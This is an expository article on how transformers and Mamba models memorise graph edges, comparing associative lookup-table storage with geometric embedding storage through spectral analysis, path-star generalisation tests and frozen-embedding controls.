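# Associative and geometric storage of graph edges in transformers and state-space models

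## Two ways to store a graph in a network

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that join them. In a graph of air travel, for example, the nodes are airports and the edges are direct flights. A hop is one step along an edge. A neural network can memorise a graph by training on its edges one at a time until it outputs a correct neighbour for any node it receives. The network's parameters can store the graph in at least two ways.

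Under associative storage, every node has an arbitrary code, and a separate matrix records which codes belong together. Under geometric storage, the codes themselves store the graph. Training arranges them so that their positions reflect which nodes are near each other, including nodes that never appeared together in the training data. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) defines and compares the two. In a lay summary, Noroozizadeh and colleagues liken associative storage to a two-column table of adjacent countries and geometric storage to an atlas. The table shows whether France borders Spain, but a reader has to chain entries together to work out how far Portugal is from Poland, which the atlas shows directly.

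A network can recall every training edge whether it stores the graph associatively or geometrically. Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, trained networks that recalled over 99.9% of what they had memorised, yet on chains and rings the codes bore almost no relation to distance in the graph. Telling the two kinds of storage apart therefore requires some knowledge of what happens inside the network.

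### How a network learns a node's neighbours

Reddy and colleagues use about the simplest version of the task. Each node's name is an integer. The network receives one node's integer and must predict a node that an edge leads to from there. It never receives a list of edges or any measure of distance, so whatever it stores about the graph comes only from the correct answers in training.

The network first looks up the node's embedding, a vector that represents the node (128 numbers in the main experiments). Embeddings start out random. One or more middle layers then transform the vector. At the output, the network takes the dot product of the result with a vector for each candidate node, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Each dot product is a logit, the score for that candidate. To turn logits into probabilities, the network raises *e* to the power of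 each logit and divides each result by their total, so higher scores give higher probabilities and the probabilities sum to one.

Training usually minimizes cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and rises steeply as the probability falls. Over many examples, gradient descent repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly, normally including the embeddings, in the direction that lowers the loss. If a node has two neighbours and the data show each equally often, the best the network can do is to give each a probability of one half. The loss is then the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, and further training cannot lower it.

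Training on single edges and nothing longer is local supervision. No example states that two nodes share a neighbour or lie five hops apart.

Many networks use tied embeddings, which means they use one table of vectors both to encode the input and to score the output. Noroozizadeh and colleagues use tied embeddings in their main experiments. Tying simplifies the mathematics because each node *u* has a single vector, Φ(*u*), whether it is an input or an output. The logit for node *v* given input node *u* is written *f*(*u*)[*v*].

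The middle layers depend on the architecture. A transformer, the design behind most large language models, alternates attention layers, which use information from earlier tokens (units of input, here nodes), with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. A state-space model such as Mamba replaces attention with a running state, a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens that it updates as it reads the sequence in order. When the input is a single node, neither mechanism has earlier tokens to use. Both architectures then reduce to a function that takes one vector and returns another, so the same two definitions of storage can apply to both.

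### Associative storage

Noroozizadeh and colleagues count a graph as stored associatively when the logit *f*(*u*)[*v*] is high only for nodes that share an edge. In its simplest form the network computes

*f*(*u*)[*v*] = Φ(*u*)ᵀ **W** Φ(*v*), with **W** = Σ Φ(*a*)Φ(*b*)ᵀ over all edges (*a*, *b*).

The product Φ(*a*)Φ(*b*)ᵀ is an outer product, a square table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the *i*th number of Φ(*a*) times the *j*th number of Φ(*b*). **W** is the sum of these tables, with one for each edge, or two if the edge runs both ways.

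The edges can be recovered from **W** if the embeddings are orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of any two different ones is zero, and each has length one. Multiplying **W** from the left by Φ(*u*) gives each edge (*a*, *b*) in the sum the factor Φ(*u*)·Φ(*a*), which is 1 when *a* is *u* and 0 otherwise. The result is the sum of the embeddings of *u*'s neighbours. Its dot product with Φ(*v*) is 1 if *v* is a neighbour of *u* and 0 if it is not.

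Exact orthogonality needs as many dimensions as there are nodes, but random vectors are nearly orthogonal in far fewer. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard fact that two random vectors of about unit length in *d* dimensions have a dot product of roughly 1/√*d*. At the width of 384 that Noroozizadeh and colleagues use for most of their large graphs, this is about 0.05. Each lookup then returns the right answer plus a little noise from every other stored edge, and the noise does no harm until there are too many edges.

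This scheme stores all of its information about which nodes are connected in **W** and none in the embeddings. One could randomly shuffle the embeddings among the nodes, rebuild **W** from the same list of edges, and have an equally good memory.

### Geometric storage

Geometric storage, at its simplest, does without the matrix:

*f*(*u*)[*v*] = Φ(*u*) · Φ(*v*).

Now the score depends only on the relative positions of the two embeddings, so the embeddings must encode the graph. Noroozizadeh and colleagues require that the logit reflect "some notion of multi-hop closeness", which they deliberately leave imprecise. Shuffling the embeddings among the nodes would destroy this memory.

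The bare dot product is too narrow for many real networks, and the same authors give a wider form:

*f*(*u*)[*v*] = Φ(*u*)ᵀ **Λ** Φ(*v*).

Here **Λ** is a diagonal matrix (zero off the diagonal). It can stretch or shrink each direction of the embedding space, or flip it where the entry is negative, but it cannot mix directions. With this form, the logits need not decrease steadily with distance. The storage still counts as geometric if a probe, a simple readout fitted to the embeddings, can recover distances from the leading directions.

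The geometry can also sit in a layer after the token embeddings, so failing to find it in the embeddings doesn't rule it out. Noroozizadeh and colleagues find it in the embeddings in their small settings, but they count a geometry in any later layer as the same phenomenon. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, expect intermediate layers to be especially important in real language models, where a name often spans several tokens and no single row of the embedding table represents the person or place.

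### A ring of six nodes

For example, a graph might have six nodes, A to F, joined in a ring in alphabetical order. Its adjacency matrix is a six-by-six table with a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere, so each row has two 1s.

In associative storage, each node can have a one-hot code, such as (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) for A and (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) for B. These codes are orthogonal. The outer product for an edge has a single 1, in the row of one node and the column of the other, so summing the outer products for all edges in both directions gives the adjacency matrix. The score of A against any node is the matrix entry for that pair.

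For geometric storage, the nodes can sit evenly around a circle of radius one, 60 degrees apart, with each node's two coordinates as its embedding. The dot product of two embeddings is then the cosine of the angle between them.

| Score given to a node at this distance | Itself | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot codes, **W** = adjacency matrix | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nodes on a unit circle | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

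When the input is A, the lookup table gives both C and D a score of 0 because neither is a neighbour of A. The circle gives C, which is two hops from A, a score of −0.5, and D, which is on the far side of the ring, a score of −1. These scores reflect each node's distance from A, even though no training example paired A with C or D. The circle also takes less storage, with two numbers per node.

The circle's flaw is that, when the task is to find a neighbour of A, A itself gets the highest score. Converting the scores to probabilities gives A about 36%, each true neighbour 22%, each node two hops away 8%, and the opposite node 5%. Enlarging the circle makes this worse. If all the scores are multiplied by ten, A gets almost 99%. Multiplying the lookup table's scores by ten gives each neighbour almost exactly the correct probability of one half. The table's cross-entropy loss can approach the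 minimum of 0.69, whereas the circle's is about 1.52 even at the best size. Guessing evenly among all six nodes would give 1.79.

So a network cannot fit these edges well with the bare circle. Noroozizadeh and colleagues report that networks usually handle this with an additional mechanism that lowers a node's score for itself. Negative entries in **Λ** can do this. They set the matter aside as a "pedantic detail". A definition can reasonably leave it out, but the loss figures show that the correction matters, and it has detectable effects on the embeddings of trained networks.

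### Eigenvectors and the graph Laplacian

The circle may look like a lucky guess. In fact its coordinates come straight out of the adjacency matrix.

The horizontal coordinates of nodes A to F are 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying this list by the adjacency matrix replaces each node's number with the sum of its two neighbours' numbers. A's neighbours are B and F, so its new number is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the same as before. B's neighbours are A and C, so its new number is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, also the same as before. The other four numbers stay the same too. When multiplying a list by a matrix only scales the list by a constant, the list is an eigenvector of that matrix and the constant is its eigenvalue. Here the eigenvalue is 1. The vertical coordinates form another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue.

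The six-node ring has six independent eigenvectors, and each is a pattern of values around the ring:

| Pattern around the ring | Number of such patterns | Eigenvalue of adjacency matrix | Eigenvalue of Laplacian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same value everywhere | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| One wave (the circle's coordinates) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Two waves | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Alternating plus and minus | 1 | −2 | 4 |

The last column concerns the graph Laplacian, which is a diagonal matrix of each node's number of edges minus the adjacency matrix. Applied to a list of node values, it measures how much each node differs from its neighbours. Eigenvectors that change slowly along the edges therefore have small eigenvalues, and those that change sharply have large ones. Noroozizadeh and colleagues use the negative Laplacian, so its top eigenvectors are the slowly changing ones. The first has the same value at every node,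 so it gives no information about position. The next ones, called the Fiedler vectors, can be used as coordinates to draw the graph. On the ring, they are the two coordinates of the circle.

Powers of the adjacency matrix show why these leading eigenvectors carry the graph's large-scale shape. In the square of the matrix, the entry for A and C is the number of ways to get from A to C in exactly two steps, and higher powers count longer walks. Raising the matrix to a power keeps the eigenvectors the same but raises each eigenvalue to that power, so patterns with large eigenvalues soon outweigh those with small ones.

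On this ring, the alternating pattern has eigenvalue −2, as large in size as the top eigenvalue, because a walker who must move at every step is always an even number of hops from home after an even number of steps. Letting the walker stay put breaks this tie by adding 1 to every eigenvalue, which makes them 3, 2, 2, 0, 0 and −1. Squaring the matrix turns these into 9, 4, 4, 0, 0 and 1, and the entries of the squared matrix are 3 for a node with itself, 2 at one hop, 1 at two hops and 0 at three. Two steps of walking have turned a table of edges into a graded measure of distance. Almost all of the grading comes from the circle's coordinates, which contribute between +1.33 and −1.33 depending on the pair. The alternating pattern adds or subtracts 0.17, and the flat pattern adds 1.5 to every entry.

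An embedding that keeps the slow patterns and drops the rest has roughly the same effect as a longer walk, which is how single edges can yield information about distant pairs. Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe geometric storage as a factorisation of the adjacency matrix that gives less weight to the lower eigenvectors. In their account, this filtering is the extra computation that produces information absent from the list of edges.

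The wider definition with **Λ** also allows embeddings built from the graph's eigenvectors to produce the same scores as the lookup table. If the embeddings keep all six eigenvectors, each scaled to length one and then multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue's absolute value, and **Λ** holds only the eigenvalues' signs (plus or minus one), the scores are 1 for neighbours and 0 for everything else. The logits then look purely local, but the ring can still be recovered from the two embedding coordinates with one wave.

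If the six patterns keep length one and the full eigenvalues move into **Λ**, the scores again match the table. The six embeddings are then orthogonal to one another, and **Λ** is exactly the sum of outer products in the associative definition, so the same network satisfies both formulas. The embeddings therefore distinguish the two kinds of storage more than the formula does. Geometric embeddings give the graph's leading patterns more length than the others, while associative embeddings spread evenly over all directions, as random codes do.

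### Where the two ideas come from

The lookup table is the much older idea. In a 1969 *Nature* paper, David Willshaw, Peter Buneman and Christopher Longuet-Higgins described a memory made of a grid of switches. It stores a pair of patterns by turning on the switch wherever an active input line crosses an active output line. John Hopfield's 1982 network stores patterns as the sum of each pattern's outer product with itself, and recovers a whole pattern from a damaged copy. Both were meant partly as models of the brain.

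The idea reached transformers through their feed-forward layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that such a layer computes *f*(**x**·**K**ᵀ)·**V**, where *f* is a simple nonlinear function. The layer compares the input **x** with each row of **K**, the keys, and uses the results as weights for adding up the rows of **V**, the values. To see what the keys respond to, they sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer language model and showed human experts the 25 text fragments that activated each key most strongly. The experts found at least one recurring pattern for every key. The evidence for the values was weaker. In the upper layers, the word a value favoured most matched the actual next word of its key's top fragment up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance. In at least 68% of the examples they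 checked, a layer's top prediction differed from that of every value in it. The layer has the form of a lookup table, but its output blends hundreds of entries instead of returning one. Researchers still interpret the layers as key-value memories, as in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

Bietti and colleagues froze the embeddings of a two-layer transformer at random values and proved that gradient descent on a matrix between fixed embeddings produces a weighted sum of outer products of output and input embeddings. In *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, Wang and Sato (2024) discussed this construction alongside that of Geva and colleagues and gave the weight for each pair of tokens as the logarithm of the probability that one follows the other.

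Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, then worked out how much such a matrix can hold. With random embeddings in *d* dimensions, it can store about as many one-to-one associations as it has parameters, *d*², up to logarithmic factors. With one-hot codes, the limit is only *d*. Random embeddings allow more because their codes can overlap slightly. The network can tolerate this overlap because it only has to rank the right answer first, whereas a Hopfield network must reproduce it exactly. A single step of gradient descent on a simplified loss is enough to build the matrix.

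These are strong results, but both depend on fixed embeddings. Bietti and colleagues froze theirs to avoid the difficult dynamics of learning representations. Nichani and colleagues give a better reason, which is that many tasks share the embeddings in a large network, so they can't be tailored to any one memory. That may well be true of a large language model, but it leaves open what happens when a network trains its embeddings on only one graph.

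Work on other questions has found signs that such embeddings take on structure. In *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to write out routes between nodes of a graph with one-way edges. They reduced the model to a single attention layer and found that a short procedure reproduced it. The procedure adds a vector for the goal to one for the current node, then moves to the node whose embedding has the largest dot product with the sum. On 500 held-out pairs of start and goal, the procedure was right 99.8% of the time and the full model 99.6%. The procedure works because the dot products between goal and candidate nodes fall as their distance in the graph grows.

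Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, found both associative and geometric storage in one small model. Each token stands for a string of bits, and the network must identify a hidden token from a sample of others that mostly differ from it in few bits. The tokens can be pictured as corners of a many-dimensional cube, where the number of differing bits is the distance in hops. After training, one weight matrix of the transformer closely resembled a sum of outer products. When the embeddings had fewer dimensions than there were tokens, their dot products also fell almost linearly with the number of differing bits. With more dimensions than tokens, frozen random embeddings also worked, and Jiang and colleagues attributed the geometric structure to the shortage of dimensions. Noroozizadeh and colleagues dispute this because they find geometric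 structure in networks with plenty of dimensions.

*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) provides looser evidence for geometric storage. It tracked a transformer as it learned to answer questions that require combining two facts. The internal vectors for the same intermediate entity were scattered at first, then formed tight clusters as the answers improved. These clusters show that the model represents an entity consistently across questions, but they don't show that it has a map of the distances between entities.

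In all three studies, the training data contained more than isolated edges. Khona's included whole routes, Jiang's included samples from a hidden structure, and Ye's included two-step questions. Any of these could have given the embeddings their geometric structure. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models on single edges alone, and the embeddings still came to reflect the wider graph.

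## Testing by behaviour: paths the network was never shown

One way to tell whether a network stores edges as a lookup table or as a geometry is to test it on nodes that are far apart in the graph. Noroozizadeh and colleagues chose a task that a network with only a lookup table would have to solve by chaining several lookups. Such a chain should be very hard to learn, so correct answers would be evidence of geometric storage.

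### The path-star task

A path-star graph has a root from which many separate paths, or arms, of equal length run outwards. The node at the far end of an arm is its leaf. The number of arms is *d*, and each path has ℓ nodes, counting the root.

The network receives a leaf and must write out the path from the root to that leaf. Noroozizadeh and colleagues train it on a mixture of edge examples and path examples, all from one fixed graph. The edge examples cover every edge in both directions. The path examples show the full path for 75% of the leaves, and the rest are for testing. Since the arms share only the root, no training path includes any edge from a test path. The network has therefore seen every edge on a test path, but only in separate edge examples.

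Most of each path is easy to predict because the root is always the same and, once the network has written the first node after it, each later node is the only child of the one before. The hard step is the first one away from the root, where the network must choose among *d* children. A random guess there is right one time in *d*.

Elimination would not help much. With 10,000 arms, the network trains on 7,500 paths and is tested on 2,500 new ones. Even if it ruled out the 7,500 first nodes from training because they belong to other leaves, its chance of guessing right would rise only from 0.01% to 0.04%.

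### Why a lookup table should make the first step hard

A network with only a lookup table has to find the right arm by working backwards from the leaf, recalling each node's parent until it reaches a child of the root. On a path of ℓ nodes this takes ℓ − 2 recalls, so four for six nodes and eight for ten. (Noroozizadeh and colleagues put the number at ℓ, but by their own numbering of the nodes it is ℓ − 2.) The network must do all of this internally, because it has to choose the arm's first node before any other.

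A transformer with a dozen layers has enough depth for such a chain, but the chain is hard to learn when only the final answer counts. If the network gets three of the four recalls right and one wrong, it outputs the wrong node, and its loss is about as bad as if it had got all four wrong. The loss therefore gives gradient descent no indication that the network was close. Noroozizadeh and colleagues compare this to looking for a needle in a haystack. The number of possible chains grows exponentially with ℓ and nearly all of them are equally bad, so the time needed to find the right one should grow exponentially too.

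Feedback at each hop would remove the problem. Training could provide it by starting with short paths and working up to long ones, or by having the network output the intermediate nodes as it traces a path. The path-star task rules out both. All its paths have the same length, and in the strictest version the network trains only on the first step and gets no feedback on the other nodes.

Geometric storage makes the task much easier. If the embeddings of all the nodes on an arm cluster around a common direction, the network only has to pick the child of the root whose embedding lines up best with the leaf's. This rule is the same for every arm, so training on 7,500 of them carries over to the other 2,500. Applying the rule also takes only one step, however long the arm is.

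This reasoning assumes a hardness that is mostly unproved. Existing theorems usually show that gradient descent must have difficulty learning at least one function in a class, which may not be the one at hand. For a single fixed function, there are even contrived starting weights from which gradient descent provably succeeds. The main exception concerns parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Abbe and colleagues, and separately Shoshani and Shamir, proved that gradient descent has difficulty learning one fixed parity function, and this result extends to chaining facts that appear in a prompt. Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave open whether it also extends to facts stored in the weights.

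The evidence for hardness is therefore mainly experimental. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that a transformer with frozen embeddings fails the path-star task (discussed in the next section). The other evidence comes from an earlier version of the task, in which the prompt contains the graph.

### The same task with the graph in the prompt

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduced the path-star task as one that ordinary training cannot solve. In that paper, every example uses a new graph with random labels. The prompt lists the edges in shuffled order, followed by the root and the goal leaf, and the network must write the path between them. The same label may mark a leaf in one example and a node beside the root in another, so the token embeddings cannot hold a map of the graph, and the network has to trace the edges in the prompt.

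It fails even with two arms of five nodes each, and the failure develops in two stages. In next-token training, the network predicts each token from the correct earlier ones, whatever it would have written itself. So it can predict every node after the first step by finding the previous node in the list of edges and copying its child. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Copying is much easier to learn than tracing the path back from the goal. Once the network copies reliably, the loss on those nodes is close to zero, and training on them no longer moves it towards the real solution.

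The network must still learn the first step, now without help from the rest of the path. It memorises the answers for the training graphs. On a new graph, it follows an arm correctly to the end but picks that arm at random, so it often reaches the wrong leaf.

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) tracked what the network learned during training. It learned the start node first and then the goal, which is easy because it always comes last. Next it learned the intermediate nodes through the copying shortcut. On the first step of the path, its accuracy rose on the training graphs but stayed at chance on new ones.

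The first step is hard to learn even without the shortcut. To test whether the shortcut caused the difficulty, perhaps by steering training into a bad solution, Bachmann and Nagarajan removed the rest of the path and trained GPT-2 Large on the first step alone. With five nodes per path, the model scored 50.2% on graphs with two arms, 18.9% with five, 10.4% with ten and 4.5% with twenty, about what guessing would give. The shortcut only takes away help that the later nodes might have provided.

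In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), two-layer transformers learned a small version of the task, with two arms of three nodes each. Those trained to predict two tokens at a time learned to attend to the goal and trace back from it, while those trained to predict one token at a time showed no such pattern. An eight-layer transformer developed the same backward tracing on five arms of five nodes each. The architecture can therefore do the tracing, but next-token training does not teach it.

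Longer chains remain difficult in related tasks. In *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), small transformers trained from scratch learned to plan on graphs they had not seen. They solved most cases that needed three steps, but performance fell quickly as the number of steps or branches grew.

### Results for transformers and Mamba

The results are very different when the graph is in the weights. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained a GPT-style transformer from scratch, with 12 layers and a width of 384, or 784 for the longest paths. The table gives the accuracies they plotted in the October 2025 version of their paper. It also includes their runs with the graph in the prompt. The last column for those rows comes from Bachmann and Nagarajan.

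| Where the graph is | Arms | Nodes per path | Chance | Full path correct | First step, trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 5,000 | 5 | 0.02% | 100% | 100% |
| Weights | 10,000 | 6 | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |
| Weights | 10,000 | 10 | 0.01% | 40% | 57.16% |
| Prompt | 2 | 5 | 50% | 50% | 50.2% |
| Prompt | 10 | 5 | 10% | 10% | 10.4% |
| Prompt | 20 | 5 | 5% | 5% | 4.5% |

In the second row, the graph has about 50,000 nodes, and the network picked the right child out of 10,000 for every leaf it had not practised on. When a network of similar design was given the graph in the prompt, it could not choose correctly between two children.

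Accuracy falls to 57% on the longest paths, which is still thousands of times better than chance. If the network solves the task in a single geometric step, path length should not matter much. But the graph with ten-node paths also has about 90,000 nodes to fit into the embedding space, and the network trained on it was wider, so the drop could have several causes.

The last column matters most for the argument. When the network trains on full paths, it might learn from the later nodes to trace backwards, as it does in multi-token training. This could happen if the copying shortcut is slower to learn when the edges are in the weights. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested for this by checking the order in which the network learned the nodes. A network that traces backwards should learn the node next to the leaf first and the first step last. The network followed that order when the graph was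 in the prompt and the shortcut was disabled, but it followed no particular order when the graph was in the weights. Training on the first step alone is a more direct check because it leaves no later nodes to learn from, and the network still succeeded.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues got similar results with a Mamba model of the same depth and width as the transformer. It reached up to 100% accuracy on unseen paths, whether trained on full paths or on the first step alone, and it also learned the nodes in no particular order. Mamba has no attention layers, so the ability does not depend on attention.

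A path-star graph requires only one real decision, so Noroozizadeh and colleagues also tried a tree-star graph, in which every node between the root and the leaves has two children and the network has to choose at every step. In one test, they held out whole branches from the root, so that test paths shared only the root with training paths. In the other, they held out individual leaves. The transformer beat chance in both tests, but it performed much worse on the held-out branches than on the held-out leaves.

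Success on held-out leaves is weaker evidence of a geometry. If a test leaf has a sibling that appeared in training, then training has already covered the entire path to their shared parent. The network can find that parent with one lookup from the test leaf, so it needs very little chaining to reach the right answer. Only the split by branches repeats the conditions of the path-star task, and performance was worse on that split.

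### What can make the test fail

A network may fail the path-star task even if its embeddings contain a useful geometry. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that several details of training affect the outcome.

Performance depends on the direction of the edges in the training data. Because of the reversal curse, a language model trained to produce B after A often cannot produce A when given B. A transformer that saw only edges pointing away from the root did badly at writing paths in either direction. With only edges pointing towards the root, it could write many paths from leaf to root, mainly on the smaller graphs, but failed from root to leaf. It needed edges in both directions to succeed from root to leaf.

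The network failed with only rootward edges, even though those edges contain everything needed to trace a leaf to its arm. It could often follow them when it wrote down each node along the way, but it failed when it had to reach the end of the chain before writing anything, as one would expect if chained lookups are hard to learn. A test should therefore not ask for paths from leaf to root, because these need only one lookup at a time and networks write them perfectly even when the graph is in the prompt.

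The effect of the missing edges on the geometry is less clear. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that training in one direction damages either the geometry or the network's ability to use it. On small graphs, a geometry formed even when the transformer saw each edge in only one direction. A failed path test after one-way training therefore doesn't prove that the network stored the graph associatively.

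The results also depend on pause tokens, which are dummy tokens placed after the leaf to give the network extra positions at which to compute before it answers. Noroozizadeh and colleagues used as many pause tokens as the path had nodes (five, six or ten). The network writes nothing at these positions, so they aren't a written chain of reasoning. Using more pause tokens made accuracy rise sooner in training, so a short run with too few could look like a failure.

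The order of training can also affect the result. The main experiments mix edge and path examples throughout. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues instead taught the edges first and the paths afterwards, accuracy on unseen paths briefly rose high and then collapsed. They attribute the collapse to a known problem with fine-tuning, which can damage what a network has already stored in its weights. Testing only the final network would suggest that it had never been able to find the paths.

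The success was brief, but it matters because the network had trained only on single edges before the second phase. Whatever let it find unseen paths so readily must largely have been there already. Noroozizadeh and colleagues report the peak accuracy, which can overstate a result, but the effect should be small here. A guessing network would have a 1-in-10,000 chance on each of 2,500 test leaves, so it would usually get none right and would not reach a high score by luck at any point in training.

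On small graphs, a network can briefly reach high test accuracy by chance. *Geometric Memory Reproduction* (Poveda, 2026), an informal replication, used a tree of 22 nodes with 12 leaves, and a 75% split left only three leaves for testing. A network trained only on the first step got all three right, but a comparison network with frozen embeddings also reached 100% during training before ending at 33%. When the networks trained on full paths, neither found any of the held-out paths. With nine training paths, a network can easily memorise the answers instead of learning a rule, so these results are weak evidence about large graphs.

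In *Geometric Memory*, Poveda (2026) also tried a larger graph, with 1,000 arms, but the result was inconclusive. The run stopped after 1,231 of 10,000 planned epochs (passes through the training data) because the computing credits ran out. By then, accuracy was 100% on the training paths and 0% on the test paths. Noroozizadeh and colleagues needed a couple of thousand epochs before accuracy improved, so Poveda's run may have been too short. Poveda did not test Mamba or the full-size graphs.

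### Other tests of reasoning from stored facts

Transformers had already answered questions that combined several stored facts, but the earlier tasks were easier. Khona and colleagues used graphs of 200 nodes and training paths of different lengths, so the short paths could help the network learn the long ones. Their test paths also overlapped with the training paths, and they showed that their model built new routes by stitching together pieces of routes it had seen. Finding a new route this way is weaker evidence that the network has learned how distant nodes relate, because it only has to join familiar pieces.

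Many other studies use questions with just two hops. Exponential growth in difficulty is hardly noticeable at that length, so success on them is weak evidence about longer chains. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Yao and colleagues that language models can learn to answer questions with more hops, but that the training data they need grows exponentially with the number of hops. This fits the hardness argument well.

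Some recent results seem harder to reconcile with the success on path-star graphs. In *DiscoLoop* (2026), networks learned facts from two graphs but were trained on multi-hop questions about only the first. The second graph plays much the same role as the held-out arms. An ordinary transformer failed at two-hop questions about both graphs, and its accuracy on three-hop questions about the second stayed near zero throughout training. A looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times so it can reuse a stored fact at each hop, answered about 40% of two-hop questions correctly on the first graph and 5% on the second. A modified looped design reached about 90% on the second.

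The difference may come from the kind of question. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) describes a common form of the multi-hop task, in which each fact consists of two entities and a named relation between them. To find the birthplace of someone's mother, for example, the network has to follow the relation "mother" and then the relation "birthplace". Many other entities are also two hops from that person, so closeness alone does not identify the right one. In a path-star graph, the right answer is the child of the root that is closest to the leaf. A geometry that records only closeness would therefore solve the path-star task but be of little use for the birthplace question. This explanation is untested, but if it is right, failure on questions with named relations is poor evidence against geometric storage.

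Ranking items is another task that can be solved from position alone. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts and colleagues, 2025), transformers learned which of two neighbouring items in a ranking was larger and then had to compare items further apart. With seven items, they did well when they had learned the ranking in their weights and did poorly when it was in the prompt. The path-star task shows the same contrast, but the evidence here is weaker because a ranking can be stored as a single number per item and each question has only two possible answers.

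The clearest negative result comes from *ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024). In this line of work, a network receives a start node and a target and must write a path between them. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) describes the information the network needs as two tables, the adjacency matrix and the reachability matrix. The reachability matrix records which nodes can eventually lead to which targets. A good next step must be adjacent to the current node and able to reach the target.

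Wang and colleagues found that, on graphs of fewer than 500 nodes, transformers did not learn reachability that was absent from the training paths. If A led to B in one path and B led to C in another, the network did not learn that A leads to C. They attributed this to the training objective, since learning the unobserved connections would raise the training loss.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues instead suspect the cause is that the ALPINE networks trained only on paths, never on separate edges. Edge direction could also matter, because the task runs one way along directed edges, and one-way training was enough to make the path-star test fail. Adding single edges to the ALPINE training data, first in one direction and then in both, would help separate these explanations. Until someone does that, it is hard to say whether the ALPINE networks lacked a geometry or had one but couldn't use it.

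Geometric storage might even cause some errors on path tests. *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (2026) trained a six-layer transformer on paths from a fixed graph. The model reached nearly perfect accuracy, then steadily got worse as training continued. It increasingly jumped to a node several hops away as though an edge led there. This error would be expected if the network scored nodes by closeness and began to score distant nodes too highly. But the training data consisted of whole paths, so the network could also have learned to skip ahead because those nodes often appeared together. Either way, a score that counts only flawless paths would fall even while the network still encoded roughly where the target was.

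## Testing by freezing the embeddings

A network can fail a path test for reasons unrelated to how it stores edges. Freezing the embeddings is a more direct test because it prevents them from storing anything about the graph and shows what the network can still do. Theorists such as Nichani and colleagues froze embeddings to work out how much a single matrix can store. Here the frozen network is a control for one with trainable embeddings.

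The test goes as follows:

1. Give every node a random embedding, as at the start of ordinary training.
2. Hold the embedding table at those values, so that gradient descent adjusts only the other weights.
3. Train on the usual data, with the usual loss and optimiser.
4. Train a second network that is identical except that its embeddings can change.
5. Compare the two on the training edges and on anything else of interest, such as unseen paths.

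The comparison can show whether the architecture can store the data as a lookup table at all, what extra resources this requires, such as a wider network, and which abilities disappear when the embeddings cannot change. Testing for lost abilities is useful only after the frozen network has learned the edges, since a network that has not stored a graph will fail at everything else too.

### A network with one trainable layer

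Noroozizadeh and colleagues ran the cleanest version of the test on TinyNN, a linear network with no attention and a single layer between tied embedding tables. Its score for node *v* given node *u* is essentially Φ(*u*)ᵀ **W** Φ(*v*), which is the associative formula. With Φ frozen, only **W** can store which nodes are connected by an edge.

Training can't easily slip a geometry into **W** either. Suppose that the codes are exactly orthogonal, that each has length one, and that every node appears equally often in training. One step of plain gradient descent then changes each score by

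Δ*f*(*u*)[*v*] = η (*q*(*v*|*u*) − *p*(*v*|*u*)),

where η is the step size, *q* is the share of *u*'s training examples that have *v* as the answer, and *p* is the probability the network currently gives to *v*. For a node two hops from *u* and a node seven hops away, *q* is zero in both cases. If the two start with the same score, they keep the same score throughout training. Learning that B is next to C never affects the scores for A. Random codes overlap slightly, so in practice there is some leakage between nodes, but it doesn't follow distance in the graph.

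Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested TinyNN on four small graphs: a ring of 15 nodes, a four-by-four grid, a path-star graph with four arms, and an irregular graph in two disconnected pieces. With frozen embeddings, TinyNN learned every edge, meaning that each node's neighbours ranked highest in the output. At a width of 512, this took as few as two training steps. With trainable embeddings, the network developed a geometry.

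For TinyNN, the frozen version's success is unsurprising. If there are at least as many dimensions as nodes, random codes are almost certain to be linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), and then for any table of scores there is a **W** that produces it. The experiment also shows that gradient descent finds such a **W** in practice. The network could therefore have learned a lookup table, so a lack of alternatives can't explain why it developed a geometry instead.

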